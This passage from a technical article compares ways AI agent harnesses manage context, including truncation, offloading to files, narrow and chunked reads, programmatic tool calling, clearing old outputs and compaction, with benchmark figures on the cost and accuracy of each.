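Truncating the output provides nearly all of the token savings, and keeping the full log in a file adds few tokens. Rerunning the build instead may be quick, but it can also take an hour, and a build system that skips finished steps may print a different log the second time. With OpenDev's 500-character preview, offloading would use about 1,600 tokens, but the agent would have to look in the saved file for the build result at the end of the log.

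The search may also fail. Some compilers and linkers report a missing function as an "undefined reference" without using the word "error", and harmless lines can contain the word in a file name. In a large project, the search results could themselves exceed the threshold.

### What offloading costs

Each time the agent looks into a saved file, it makes another request that includes the whole context. Suppose the context holds 100,000 tokens and the harness replaces an output of 2,700 tokens with a 200-token preview. That keeps 2,500 tokens out of every later request, but one extra turn to search the file makes the model read the other 100,000 again. The total number of tokens processed falls only if the task continues for more than 40 turns after that. In the log example, the agent looked into the file when its context held only about 20,000 tokens, so the tokens saved made up for the two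 extra requests at the next turn. Offloading therefore frees room in the context immediately, but if the agent needs the file later, offloading an output just above the threshold can use up a spending budget faster.

A more serious risk is that the agent doesn't open the file when it should. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required running PHREEQC, a simulator of chemical reactions in water. In one condition, the simulator's report went straight into the context, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary. In another, the agent received a table of contents and had to read the relevant lines from a file. With the table of contents, three GPT models left the report unopened in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

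The GPT models usually answered from a second file, which they had asked the simulator to write and which gave the same values with more digits. In one question about acidity, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. To test whether the way the report was delivered caused such errors, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation and continued each run both ways. Its accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the table of contents.

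Telling the agents which file to trust almost eliminated the skipping, while telling them to round correctly didn't help. With the instruction about which file to trust, they answered correctly in about 99% of the runs in which they saw the right value, and GPT-5.4 scored about eight points higher than it did with the report in its context. The loss depends on the model and on whether the agent has another source to answer from, but it isn't confined to chemistry. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which delivering search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations of harness and model.

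A preview can cause a similar mistake if it looks complete. For instance, the first lines of a test report may all be passes, and an agent that takes them for the whole report has no reason to open the file.

Saved files also raise a security problem because tool outputs can contain passwords and access keys, for example when a command prints its configuration. Joshi lists unredacted secrets in saved outputs among the cases that a harness has to test for. Even if the harness hides a key in the preview, the key may remain in the file, where later commands can read it, and it can stay there after the task ends. The harness should remove secrets before saving, restrict access to the files and delete them when the agent no longer needs them.

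### Where to set the threshold

Harnesses set very different limits on the size of a tool output. Sehgal and colleagues found that LangChain's core library keeps only the first 500 characters, while the smolagents framework deletes the middle of anything over 20,000. Zhang and colleagues set their limit at 100,000 characters. GPT-5.2 was then about as accurate as when the report was always in the context, because most reports fitted within the limit and the agent had no separate file that it might fail to read. But an output of that size can take up 25,000 tokens, and a few of them would fill much of a 200,000-token window.

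In ordinary coding work, the choice may rarely matter. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 recorded runs of coding agents and found a median tool output of 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the model and harness. Nine out of ten outputs were below about 1,300 tokens, so even OpenDev's threshold would have affected fewer than one in ten. The harnesses had already shortened some outputs, so some raw outputs were larger than these figures suggest. Still, a threshold seems to protect mainly against rare, very large outputs, and it won't do much when hundreds of small ones fill the context.

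Tests that directly compare truncation limits are easy to get wrong. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 coding tasks and at first took the similar costs as evidence that truncation made no difference. But the logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each output, so nobody could tell whether any output had reached either limit.

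## How can an agent ask for less at a time?

An agent chooses its commands, so it can often avoid creating a large output that would then need truncation or offloading. A scoped command returns only the data needed for the next decision. Chunking splits one large operation into smaller ones over several turns. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that goes through the data, and only what the program prints enters the context.

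### Narrow commands

Most broad commands have a narrower version that works in two steps:

| What the agent wants | Broad command | Narrow commands |
|---|---|---|
| To change one function in a long file | Print the whole file | Search for the function's name, then print the 60 lines around it |
| To find where a project handles logins | List every file in every folder | Count the files that mention "login", then list them if there are few |
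| To see whether a change broke anything | Run all tests with full output | Run all tests with one line per failure, then run one failing test in full |
| To check for unpaid orders in a database | Fetch the whole table of orders | Ask for the number of unpaid orders, then for the first 20 |

At ten tokens per line, as in the build log, reading a 3,000-line file takes 30,000 tokens, while the search and the 60 lines take about 700. The agent can guard against common search terms by counting the matching files before listing them. If "login" occurs in 4,000 files, the agent then reads one number instead of 4,000 lines.

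Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that a file's name, folder, size and date can suggest what it contains before the agent opens it. Looking up these details uses almost no context.

Locating text and then reading it works best when the agent can use the result of the first step directly in the second. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), the search tool returns line numbers and the reading tool accepts a range of them. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) uses names instead of line numbers. Its reading tool returns small files in full but only an outline of large ones, and the agent then requests a single function or class.

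Without such links, agents read the same code twice. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,200 runs of Claude Code and of mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that works through shell commands. In 64% to 92% of tasks, depending on the harness and model, the agent retrieved code that an earlier retrieval had fully covered. These repeats made up 5% to 11% of the cost. One cause was that mini-SWE-agent often printed files without line numbers, then had to search them again for the lines to edit. This kind of repeat was rarer in Claude Code, whose reading tool includes line numbers.

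Narrow test runs can cause repeats too. In 50% to 83% of tasks, agents reran the same tests without having changed the code, sometimes because the first output was cut off or unclear. An agent can avoid this by saving the full report to a file and printing only the summary. Running one test alone can also miss a failure that occurs only after certain other tests have run.

Instructions can change some of an agent's wasteful habits. Hu and colleagues wrote seven general principles, such as stating a hypothesis before retrieving code and reusing what is already in the context. Adding these to the system prompt cut costs by 8% to 42% in six of eight combinations of agent and benchmark, with almost no loss in tasks solved. The principles also cover tests and scripts, so only some of the saving comes from narrower reading.

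### What a narrow query misses

An agent can search only for something it can name. Suppose a bug report mentions a "timeout", but the code calls the limit `MAX_WAIT`. A search for "timeout" may return a few plausible lines from elsewhere and miss the cause. Truncated output can include a notice that text is missing, but this search returned every match, so the agent gets no warning that it missed the relevant code.

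*ContextBench* (2026) measures how much relevant code agents find. Experts marked the code needed to resolve 1,136 software issues, and a program compared it with the code that agents looked at. On a subset of 500 tasks, GPT-5 in five harnesses saw on average only 46% to 61% of the needed lines, and only 20% to 32% of the lines it looked at were needed.

The agents probably had enough room for the marked code but evidently looked in the wrong places. The experts marked about 460 lines per task on average, or roughly 5,000 tokens at ten tokens per line. The agents could have read several times that amount and still had most of their windows free. However, the marked code is only one selection that is enough to solve the task, and an agent can sometimes succeed without seeing all of it.

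Agents find more when they can describe what they want in ordinary language. One tool set in *The Devil Is in the Interface* lets the agent send a question to a second copy of the model, which tries several searches and returns code excerpts. With this tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 64% of the relevant files, up from 58% without it, but the share of its reading that was relevant fell from 92% to 82%. When the agent did its own searches, they varied less between attempts, so repeated attempts tended to miss the same files. The tool barely changed how many tasks the agents solved.

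In a small project, reading everything can be the better choice. Yubeaton and colleagues had some Verilog agents follow a fixed order of steps, which began with printing every file in full. Three of the four models solved more tasks this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 42.4% to 47.6%, while GLM-4.7's fell by one point. The instructions also required a written plan and several checks, so the extra reading may not explain the gain. In a repository with thousands of files, printing every file would overflow any current window.

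### How much to read at once

Even when an agent knows which file it needs, someone has to decide how many lines each request should return. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested this early on in *SWE-agent*. They gave GPT-4 Turbo, which had a 128,000-token window, special commands for viewing, searching and editing files. They then changed one part at a time and ran the agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks.

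| Part changed | Setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| File viewer | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
| | 100 lines at a time (standard) | 18.0% |
| | Whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results | Short list of all matches (standard) | 18.0% |
| | One match at a time | 12.0% |
| | No special search command | 15.7% |

The gap between showing 100 lines and showing the whole file was 16 tasks out of 300, which is suggestive but could be partly due to chance. The search comparison is more informative because Yang and colleagues saw what went wrong. When the tool showed one match at a time, the agent tended to step through all of them, using up its budget or context window. It solved fewer tasks than the same agent with no special search command. The standard search tool returned at most 50 matches. If there were more, it returned only a message requesting a more specific query.

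More recent tools return much more at once. The reading tool in *AT-AT* (2026), which rewrites tool descriptions based on past agent runs, returns up to 2,000 lines or about 50 kilobytes (up to 12,500 tokens), whichever limit comes first. The rewritten description advises agents to prefer one large window over many small ones, and to narrow any search that reaches the limit of 100 matches.

Reading a file all at once makes sense if the agent needs most of it. Suppose the context holds 50,000 tokens and the agent reads 2,000 short lines, or 20,000 tokens. If it reads them all at once, the next request has 70,000 input tokens. If it makes twenty reads of 100 lines, the context ends up the same size, but the requests that follow the reads total about 1.2 million input tokens. If the agent needs only 100 lines and knows where they are, reading just those lines keeps 19,000 tokens out of every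 later request. The best read size therefore depends on how precisely the agent knows where to find what it needs.

Whether small tools reduce token use also depends on the model. *The Devil Is in the Interface* compares plain shell access with shell access plus small tools for searching, viewing a range of lines and replacing text. With the small tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 8% more steps and used 20% more input tokens. With only the shell, it had often combined several operations in one command, such as finding a function and printing it. The weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B used about a third fewer steps and input tokens with the small tools, partly because it issued fewer faulty commands.

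A precise query can still return a long result. Hu and colleagues gave Claude Code a tool called CodeGraph, which looks up whole functions and the code connected to them. On one benchmark, repeated reading fell by 84%, but each CodeGraph query returned about 5,200 tokens, compared with 313 for an ordinary retrieval. The agent made 2.2 CodeGraph queries per task, which returned about 11,600 tokens in total. It also made eight fewer ordinary retrievals, but at the average size those would have returned only 2,600 tokens.

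### Reading in pieces

Sometimes the agent can't narrow the request because it needs the whole text or doesn't know what to search for. It can then read the text in pieces, but this alone doesn't make the text fit in the context window.

The agent from the earlier examples has room for 165,000 tokens of history. If it reads a 300,000-token log in pieces of 20,000 tokens, the first eight pieces take up 160,000 tokens and the ninth does not fit. By then the agent has read just over half of the log and has almost no room left to act on what it found.

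To get through all fifteen pieces, the agent has to write down what matters in each one, and the harness has to delete the piece before the next arrives. With a 500-token note per piece, the history is largest when the last piece arrives. It then holds that piece and fourteen notes, or 27,000 tokens in total. For a text of length $L$, pieces of size $c$ and notes of length $n$, the peak is

$$P(c) = c + \left(\frac{L}{c} - 1\right)n.$$

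Smaller pieces shrink the first term but increase the number of notes. The peak is lowest at $c = \sqrt{Ln}$, or about 12,000 tokens in this example. The total input in the table includes the agent's fixed part of 15,000 tokens in each request:

| Size of each piece | Turns | Peak history | Total input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 101,000 | 350,000 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 27,000 | 580,000 |
| 12,000 | 25 | 24,000 | 830,000 |
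| 2,000 | 150 | 76,500 | 8.1 million |

Very small pieces are worse in every respect. The calculation assumes that notes are the same length for pieces of any size. Notes on smaller pieces would probably be shorter in practice, but an agent that writes something about every piece will still accumulate a long list. Pieces of 20,000 tokens need only slightly more room than the optimum and cost about 30% less.

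The agent can also miss connections between pieces if its notes leave something out. If a warning in the second piece explains a crash in the twelfth, the agent can connect them only if it wrote the warning down before it knew about the crash. A piece can also end in the middle of an error message, so it helps to overlap neighbouring pieces by a few lines.

Chunking saves the most when the agent can stop early, which is safe only if it needs just one match. If that match could be anywhere in the log, the agent will find it within the first eight pieces about 53% of the time, without the harness having to delete anything. It can improve its chances by choosing the order in which it reads the pieces, for instance by reading a failed build's log from the end.

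### Leaving the reading to a program

The fifteen turns are necessary only because the model does the reading. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes how a program can do it instead. The model writes Python code that calls the tools as ordinary functions, and the code runs in an isolated environment. When the code calls a tool, it pauses, receives the result and continues. The result stays in the program's memory, and only what the code prints enters the model's context after the code finishes.

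A shell command that searches a file and prints ten matches works in much the same way. Programmatic tool calling extends the idea to tools outside the shell, such as a mailbox or a company database, and lets the model use loops and conditions. The model's program still does the scoping and chunking, but outside the context window. In LOCA-bench's online shop, a program could fetch every page and print only the matching products. For the 300,000-token log, it could print the number of error lines and the text around the first five, which would take one turn and perhaps 1,000 tokens.

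Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which team members have exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls the tools directly, it has to fetch 50 to 100 expense entries for each of 20 people. Anthropic puts the raw data at 200 kilobytes, or about 50,000 tokens. If a program calls the tools instead, the model receives about one kilobyte, with the names and totals of the two or three people over the limit.

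The program in this example can also hide mistakes from the model. It adds up all of a person's expenses and compares the sum with the travel limit, without checking that each expense was for travel, so someone who bought a laptop could wrongly appear to be over budget. The model might catch this if it read the entries, but it receives only a name and a total. Another example in Anthropic's documentation keeps only the log lines that contain "ERROR" and prints the last ten. If a build continues after the first failure, those ten lines may all be consequences of an earlier error that isn't printed.

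A program is suited to steps that the model can specify before seeing the data, such as adding numbers, sorting a list or comparing dates. It can't use a simple rule to decide which of 500 customer emails are complaints, so a model has to read each email in its context window.

The savings vary with the task. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens at the same accuracy. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service and needs only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and the cost rose by about 8%. Writing and starting a program takes extra tokens and time, which isn't worth it if the model has to think about each result before making the next call. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it measured spending rather than peak context.

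*The Devil Is in the Interface* shows that the two can differ considerably. One of its tool sets has the agent do everything in Python instead of the shell. All three models solved about as many tasks as before in far fewer steps, and input tokens fell by up to 56%. The table adds up everything the model wrote and everything the tools returned over an average run:

| Model | Steps, shell | Steps, Python | Tokens added, shell | Tokens added, Python |
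|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 77 | 46 | 30,800 | 28,800 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 47 | 36,800 | 37,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 55 | 59,900 | 47,000 |

For two of the models, about the same amount of text entered the context as before, but in fewer, larger portions, so the models reread it less often. Writing code saves room only if the program prints less than the tools would have returned, so an agent that prints each page as it arrives fills its window as before.

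The program can make hidden mistakes easier to detect by printing a few extra lines, such as how many records it read, how many it skipped and some of the entries it counted. In the budget example, printing one sample entry for each person over the limit would take a few hundred tokens at most, but it would reveal the laptop only if that was the entry chosen. Printing those people's largest expenses would be more likely to reveal it.

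## What can be removed after the agent has read it?

Even an agent that requests little text fills its context window if it works long enough, because the basic loop never removes anything. The harness can make room by deleting text the agent has already read or replacing it with something shorter. Some methods only delete old tool outputs, while others have a model rewrite nearly the whole history.

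### Clearing old tool outputs

Tool-result clearing replaces old tool outputs with short markers. The model's reasoning and tool calls stay, so the agent can still see which command it ran and what it concluded. To get the output back, it has to run the command again, which may be slow or give a different result.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues call this observation masking in *The Complexity Trap* (2025) and apply it on every turn. They keep the ten latest outputs in full and replace every older one with a marker. Tool output made up about 84% of an average turn in SWE-agent, the harness they used. If the same holds for the agent in the earlier examples, a 3,000-token turn shrinks to about 480 tokens once its output is masked, and the context fills after about 290 turns instead of 55.

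Other harnesses clear many outputs at once when the context reaches a set size. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tests a version that deletes all but the latest tool output when the context reaches 32,000 or 96,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. *LoHoSearch* (2026) restarts a search agent with only the original question when the context passes 80% of the window. The agent may then repeat searches that found nothing useful. Restarting, combined with checking the answer before the agent submits it, raised accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on the hard questions in the LoHoSearch benchmark. Similar methods raised accuracy by 14 points on the older BrowseComp benchmark.

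### Clearing compared with summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, also tested whether summaries are worth the extra effort. They ran three versions of SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per task. The first version kept the full history, and the second cleared old tool outputs. The third used a model to summarise 21 turns at a time and kept the last ten turns word for word. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

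| Model | Full history | Clearing | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

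Deletion and summarization both roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations, and summarization had no consistent advantage. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, the solve rate dropped under both methods, by nine points with summarization, and the paper's table marks both drops as significant. The paper nevertheless concludes that neither method significantly lowers the solve rate.

Summaries cost slightly more than clearing in most configurations, partly because writing them accounted for up to 7% of the total cost. Agents also tended to run longer with summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with clearing. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B without thinking ran longer with clearing instead.

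The number of outputs to keep depends on the harness. Ten worked well in SWE-agent, but in a small test with OpenHands the agent did much worse until the researchers raised the number to 58, possibly because OpenHands leaves failed attempts in the history, so ten turns contain less useful work. Clearing outputs can also be combined with summarising. On 50 tasks, clearing outputs from the start and summarising only after 43 turns had built up cost 7% less than clearing alone and 11% less than summarising alone. The combination lost this advantage when its settings were not tuned.

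### Following the links between steps

A result's age is a crude guide to whether the agent still needs it. A contact list from twenty turns ago may matter more than the latest directory listing. A harness can choose better what to remove if it tracks which later steps relied on which earlier results.

*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a method called Context Window Lifecycle, in which the agent records these links itself. It uses a special tool to mark the start and end of each stretch of work, called an episode. In an exploration episode, the agent gathers information and ends by describing what it learned. In an action episode, it changes something, and it starts by naming the explorations it relies on. For example, it might explore "how login works" and then start the action "fix the timeout", naming that exploration.

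When the context exceeds 80,000 tokens, a fixed program removes text in small steps until the rest fits:

- It starts with the oldest finished action, because the edited files still exist on disk. It strips search results and directory listings, then file reads and command outputs, and finally the whole episode.
- It removes an exploration only after it has removed every action that relied on it. "How login works" therefore stays at least as long as the timeout fix. In the end, only the agent's description of the exploration remains.
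- It never removes the user's messages or an episode that is still open.

No model takes part in the removal, so the removal can't introduce false statements. But if the agent forgets to declare a link, the program can remove something the agent still needs, and the agent then has to read the files again.

Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session of about 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% on average over five runs, compared with 68.40% when every task began in a fresh session. The tasks are independent, so the agent never needed anything from an earlier one. The result is good evidence that text left over from earlier tasks does little harm, but it isn't evidence that the method keeps the right text.

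A series of four connected tasks in the Linux kernel comes closer to testing that. After the first task, an agent with ordinary compaction had lost details of the code it had written and had to explore it again, while the agent with episodes still had those details. But each agent was run only once, and the agent with episodes later got stuck setting up an emulator until a person helped.

*ContextRender* (Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues, 2026) finds the links without the agent's help. Its program looks for distinctive values in each tool output, such as customer numbers, and records when the same value turns up in a later reply or tool call. In the paper's example, an agent splitting a dinner bill fetches its user's contact list at turn 8, uses two roommates' addresses from it at turns 15 and 16, and needs a third at turn 18. By then the list is too old to rank highly by recency, and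 it doesn't resemble the payment step, but the two earlier uses are evidence that it still matters.

Once the history exceeds 6,000 tokens, the program gives each tool output a score before every request:

$$U = e^{-0.3a} + \left(1 - e^{-0.2c}\right) + s.$$

Here $a$ is the output's age in turns, $c$ is the count of its later uses, and $s$ is its similarity to the task and the latest messages. A use counts for less if the same value also appears in other outputs. An output from ten turns ago gets only 0.05 for its age, but three full uses add 0.45. The program fills the 6,000 tokens with the highest-scoring outputs, each in full, and avoids near-duplicates. The others stay in storage and can return in a later request.

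With this budget, ContextRender beat five other methods in all nine combinations of model and test set. Its scores ranged from 2.3% lower to 8.5% higher than those from sending the full history. Using the reuse links as well as age and similarity raised GPT-4.1's score on the standard tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app use, from 72.6% to 75.6%. That is a difference of five tasks out of 168.

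The reported savings of 10% to 32% are probably too high. Kashmira and colleagues priced every method as if it used the prompt cache as often as the full-history runs did. ContextRender can change the history before each request, so less of that history would be in the cache.

### Cutting without rephrasing

According to Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, a summary is risky because it is usually mostly right. The agent assumes that it has all the information and doesn't go back to the files, so it never notices what is missing. Their method shortens old text but never rewords it. When the context reaches a set size, a program goes through the history once:

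| Part of the history | What stays |
|---|---|
| System prompt and task | All of it |
| The most recent turns | All of them |
| The model's older reasoning | Up to 300 characters per reply |
| Older tool calls | The tool's name and main arguments, such as a file path |
| Older tool outputs of up to 500 characters | All of them |
| Longer tool outputs | Nothing |
| Text left over from the previous compaction | Nothing |

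Because of the last rule, one compaction shortens old text and the next removes it. No text is shortened more than once, but a decision from the first hour lasts only if the agent mentioned it again or wrote it to a file. To recover a recent output, the agent can repeat the tool call, which is still in its context.

With its full context, Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks at $0.40 each. The table compares the method with the harness's own summaries at much smaller context limits.

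| Context limit | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4%, $0.24 | 61.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

The savings come from rereading less. With GLM 5.1 and the 16,000-token limit, the cost of cache reads fell from 43 to 9 cents per task. Other costs rose from 12 to 18 cents, so the total fell by about half.

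The longest runs were on KernelBench, where an agent repeatedly improves programs for graphics processors. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before step 200, half of them by about step 99, and the final programs ran 1.30 times as fast as the standard version. With CliffCompaction, the programs ran 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400.

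Summaries did almost as well, reaching 3.47 times after 400 steps at a slightly lower cost. On SWE-bench Verified, the two methods' scores differed by one to two points. The evidence against rephrasing is therefore strongest for very small contexts. Coding also suits a method that discards so much, because the agent can reread its own files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) makes this point about most tests of compaction.

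### One compaction, step by step

In most harnesses, compaction means that a model summarises the older history. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI among those that do this, and some companies now train their models for it. Pi's *Compaction Reference* gives the exact rules for one coding agent. Applied to the earlier example, with a 200,000-token window, a fixed part of 15,000 tokens and 3,000 tokens per turn, they work like this:

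1. After each turn, Pi checks whether fewer than 16,384 tokens of the window are free. This first happens after turn 57, when the context stands at 186,000 tokens.
2. Pi counts back from the newest message until it has at least 20,000 tokens, which here takes seven turns. These stay word for word. The cut can fall before a user's message or a model's reply, but it never separates a tool output from its call.
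3. Pi converts the other 50 turns to plain text. It leaves out the model's thinking and cuts each tool output to 2,000 characters, or about 500 tokens. With one output per turn and the 84% share from SWE-agent, 150,000 tokens shrink to at most 49,000.
4. A model turns this text into a summary with fixed headings for the goal, the user's constraints, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical data. Pi adds lists of the files that the agent has read and changed, which it takes from the tool calls.
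5. The next request contains the fixed part, the summary and the seven recent turns. If the summary is 2,000 tokens long, the context is now 38,000 tokens, and the agent can work for another 49 turns before the next compaction.

At the next compaction, the model writes a new summary from the old one and the newer turns, so it rewrites information from the first 50 turns a second time. If the user started the run with a single message, that message is also in the older part, and after step 5 the agent has only the summary's version of its task. CliffCompaction avoids this by always keeping the task in full.

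Step 3 also limits what the summary can contain, because the summarising model receives only about the first 50 lines of the 9,000-line build log. An error in the middle of the log can appear in the summary only if the agent repeated it in a reply or a tool call.

The original messages remain in the session file, but Pi no longer sends them to the model. The summary is plain text, so users can read it and, as Earendil points out, continue the session with a different model.

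OpenAI's API offers compaction. When the context exceeds a threshold set by the developer, the server replaces older history with an encrypted item. People can't read this item, so the developer can't check what it preserved. Developers can also send in a history for compaction themselves, but it has to fit in the model's window, so the harness has to send it before the context overflows.

### Keeping the full history outside the window

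All these methods depend on guessing what the agent will need later. A wrong guess matters less if the agent can search everything that has left the window. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) describes Scroll, a system that stores every message, tool call and tool output in a numbered log. The model writes Python code to search the log by keyword, open records by number and calculate with them. As in programmatic tool calling, only what the code prints enters the context.

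Scroll removes text when the context exceeds a set share of the window. It first replaces old tool outputs with their log entry numbers. If that isn't enough, it removes stretches of history and leaves short headlines in their place. The model wrote these headlines with its earlier replies to record the task, what it had verified and what came next. They help because an agent can't search for something it has forgotten about. Scroll merges older headlines into broader entries, so the list grows slowly.

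Lin and colleagues tested how much keeping the original messages helps on BEAM, a benchmark with questions about conversations of up to 10 million tokens. At that length, Scroll scored 73.1 out of 100 with the original messages and 19.9 when summaries replaced them. Summaries are at a particular disadvantage in this test because the model wrote them before it knew the questions. An agent in the middle of a task knows its goal, so it has a better idea of what to keep.

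### The conflict with prompt caching

Removing text can make the next request more expensive, because the provider has to reprocess everything after the first changed token. If the harness deletes the oldest 30,000 tokens of history from a 180,000-token context, the 15,000-token fixed part still comes from the cache, but the remaining 135,000 tokens don't. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, writing those tokens to the cache again costs $1.35, compared with about 5 cents to read them if nothing had been deleted. Each later request is 1.2 cents cheaper, so the deletion pays for itself only after about 108 requests.

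One large cut is a better deal. In the Pi example, compaction leaves only 23,000 tokens to write to the cache again, which costs 23 cents. The summarising model also has to read 49,000 tokens, which costs another 39 cents. Each later request then costs about 6 cents less, so compaction pays for itself after about eleven requests, excluding the cost of writing the summary.

Clearing one output per turn is the worst case. With the ten latest outputs kept, the provider processes about 30,000 tokens afresh every turn, which costs about 30 cents. Leaving everything in place costs about 10 cents even at turn 55, when the window is nearly full. The savings that Lindenbauer and colleagues measured in 2025 may therefore not hold where cached text is this cheap.

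More recent tests had similar results. Nguyen and colleagues found that dropping the oldest turns one after another made SWE-bench runs 7% to 9% more expensive than keeping the full context. On KernelBench, clearing tool outputs between summaries raised the cost per problem from $8.10 to $12.84.

Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge that frequent removals can cost more than they save, but they report 20% to 70% lower costs with their 80,000-token limit. The runs were probably cheaper because each request was shorter. They instead attribute the savings to the beginning of the context staying nearly constant as old text is removed and new text is added. That can't be right for an exact-match cache, because removing old text changes everything after it.

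### Six strategies on the same tasks

Zeng and colleagues compared six strategies on LOCA-bench, in environments that hold 128,000 tokens of information. Three of the strategies delete or summarise old text. The others include context awareness, which shows the model how much room is left in its context after each tool call, and a memory tool, which lets the model save notes to files. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

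| Strategy | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 21.3 | 38.7 |
| Clearing tool results | 12.0 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Clearing old thinking | 12.0 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Compaction | 13.3 | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Context awareness | 4.0 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Memory tool | 8.0 | 30.7 | 44.0 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0 | 30.7 | 49.3 |

Each score comes from 75 runs, so a difference of 1.3 points is a single task. With GPT-5.2, clearing tool results gained one task and compaction lost two, which could easily be chance. There was also little need for either strategy with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both strategies started at 200,000 tokens, but runs without them averaged only 141,000 tokens for GPT-5.2 and 101,000 for Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison therefore doesn't show that clearing and compaction are useless in runs that fill the window.

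DeepSeek-V3.2 is a better test of these strategies because its runs averaged 191,000 tokens, well above its threshold of 100,000. With compaction, its runs averaged nearly 1.5 million tokens, but it completed only two more tasks. Context awareness reduced its total from eight tasks to three, and the memory tool reduced it to six, though both helped the two stronger models. A strategy that requires a model to manage its own context can evidently distract a model that isn't good at it.

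Programmatic tool calling was the only strategy that helped all three models by a wide margin. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a much stronger model, Qwen3.8-Max. In the 128K environments, an agent with periodic summaries completed 86.7% of tasks and one that called its tools from code completed 89.3%, a difference of two tasks. At 256K, the agent with summaries fell to 65.3%, while the one using code still completed 85.3%. Scroll, which adds the searchable history, completed 86.7%, one task more. An agent that could look up its old history but called its tools one at a time completed only 66.7%, so on these tasks calling tools from code helped far more than being able to recover old text.

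## What does compaction lose?

Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about how much compaction matters. In one, agents that resumed from a summary failed about four in ten tasks they had previously solved every time. In the other, two models scored about the same whether the harness compacted their history once or twice per run or up to 15 times. The scores in both studies mostly reflect whether the agent finished its task, so they are weak evidence of whether it still followed the user's instructions on how to work.

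### Resuming solved tasks from a summary

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web research questions from BrowseComp, 96 bug fixes from SWE-bench and 25 office tasks from an internal test set. For each task, they took one successful run and cut it off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions. A model then condensed the history up to that point to about a tenth of its length, revising its summary if an automatic check found the length too far off. They kept the system prompt and the task word for word.

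The agent then continued from the condensed history, with its earlier changes to files still in place. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed from that point. Each kind of task always used the same agent, so the results compare the twelve models that wrote the summaries. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three continuations.

| Model writing the summary | Web research | Bug fixes | Office tasks | Overall |
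|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| HY3 | 44.3 | 72.9 | 40.0 | 57.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 39.2 | 76.0 | 40.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 34.2 | 77.1 | 32.0 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 32.9 | 75.0 | 24.0 | 52.0 |
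| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 39.2 | 70.8 | 16.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 31.6 | 66.7 | 32.0 | 48.5 |
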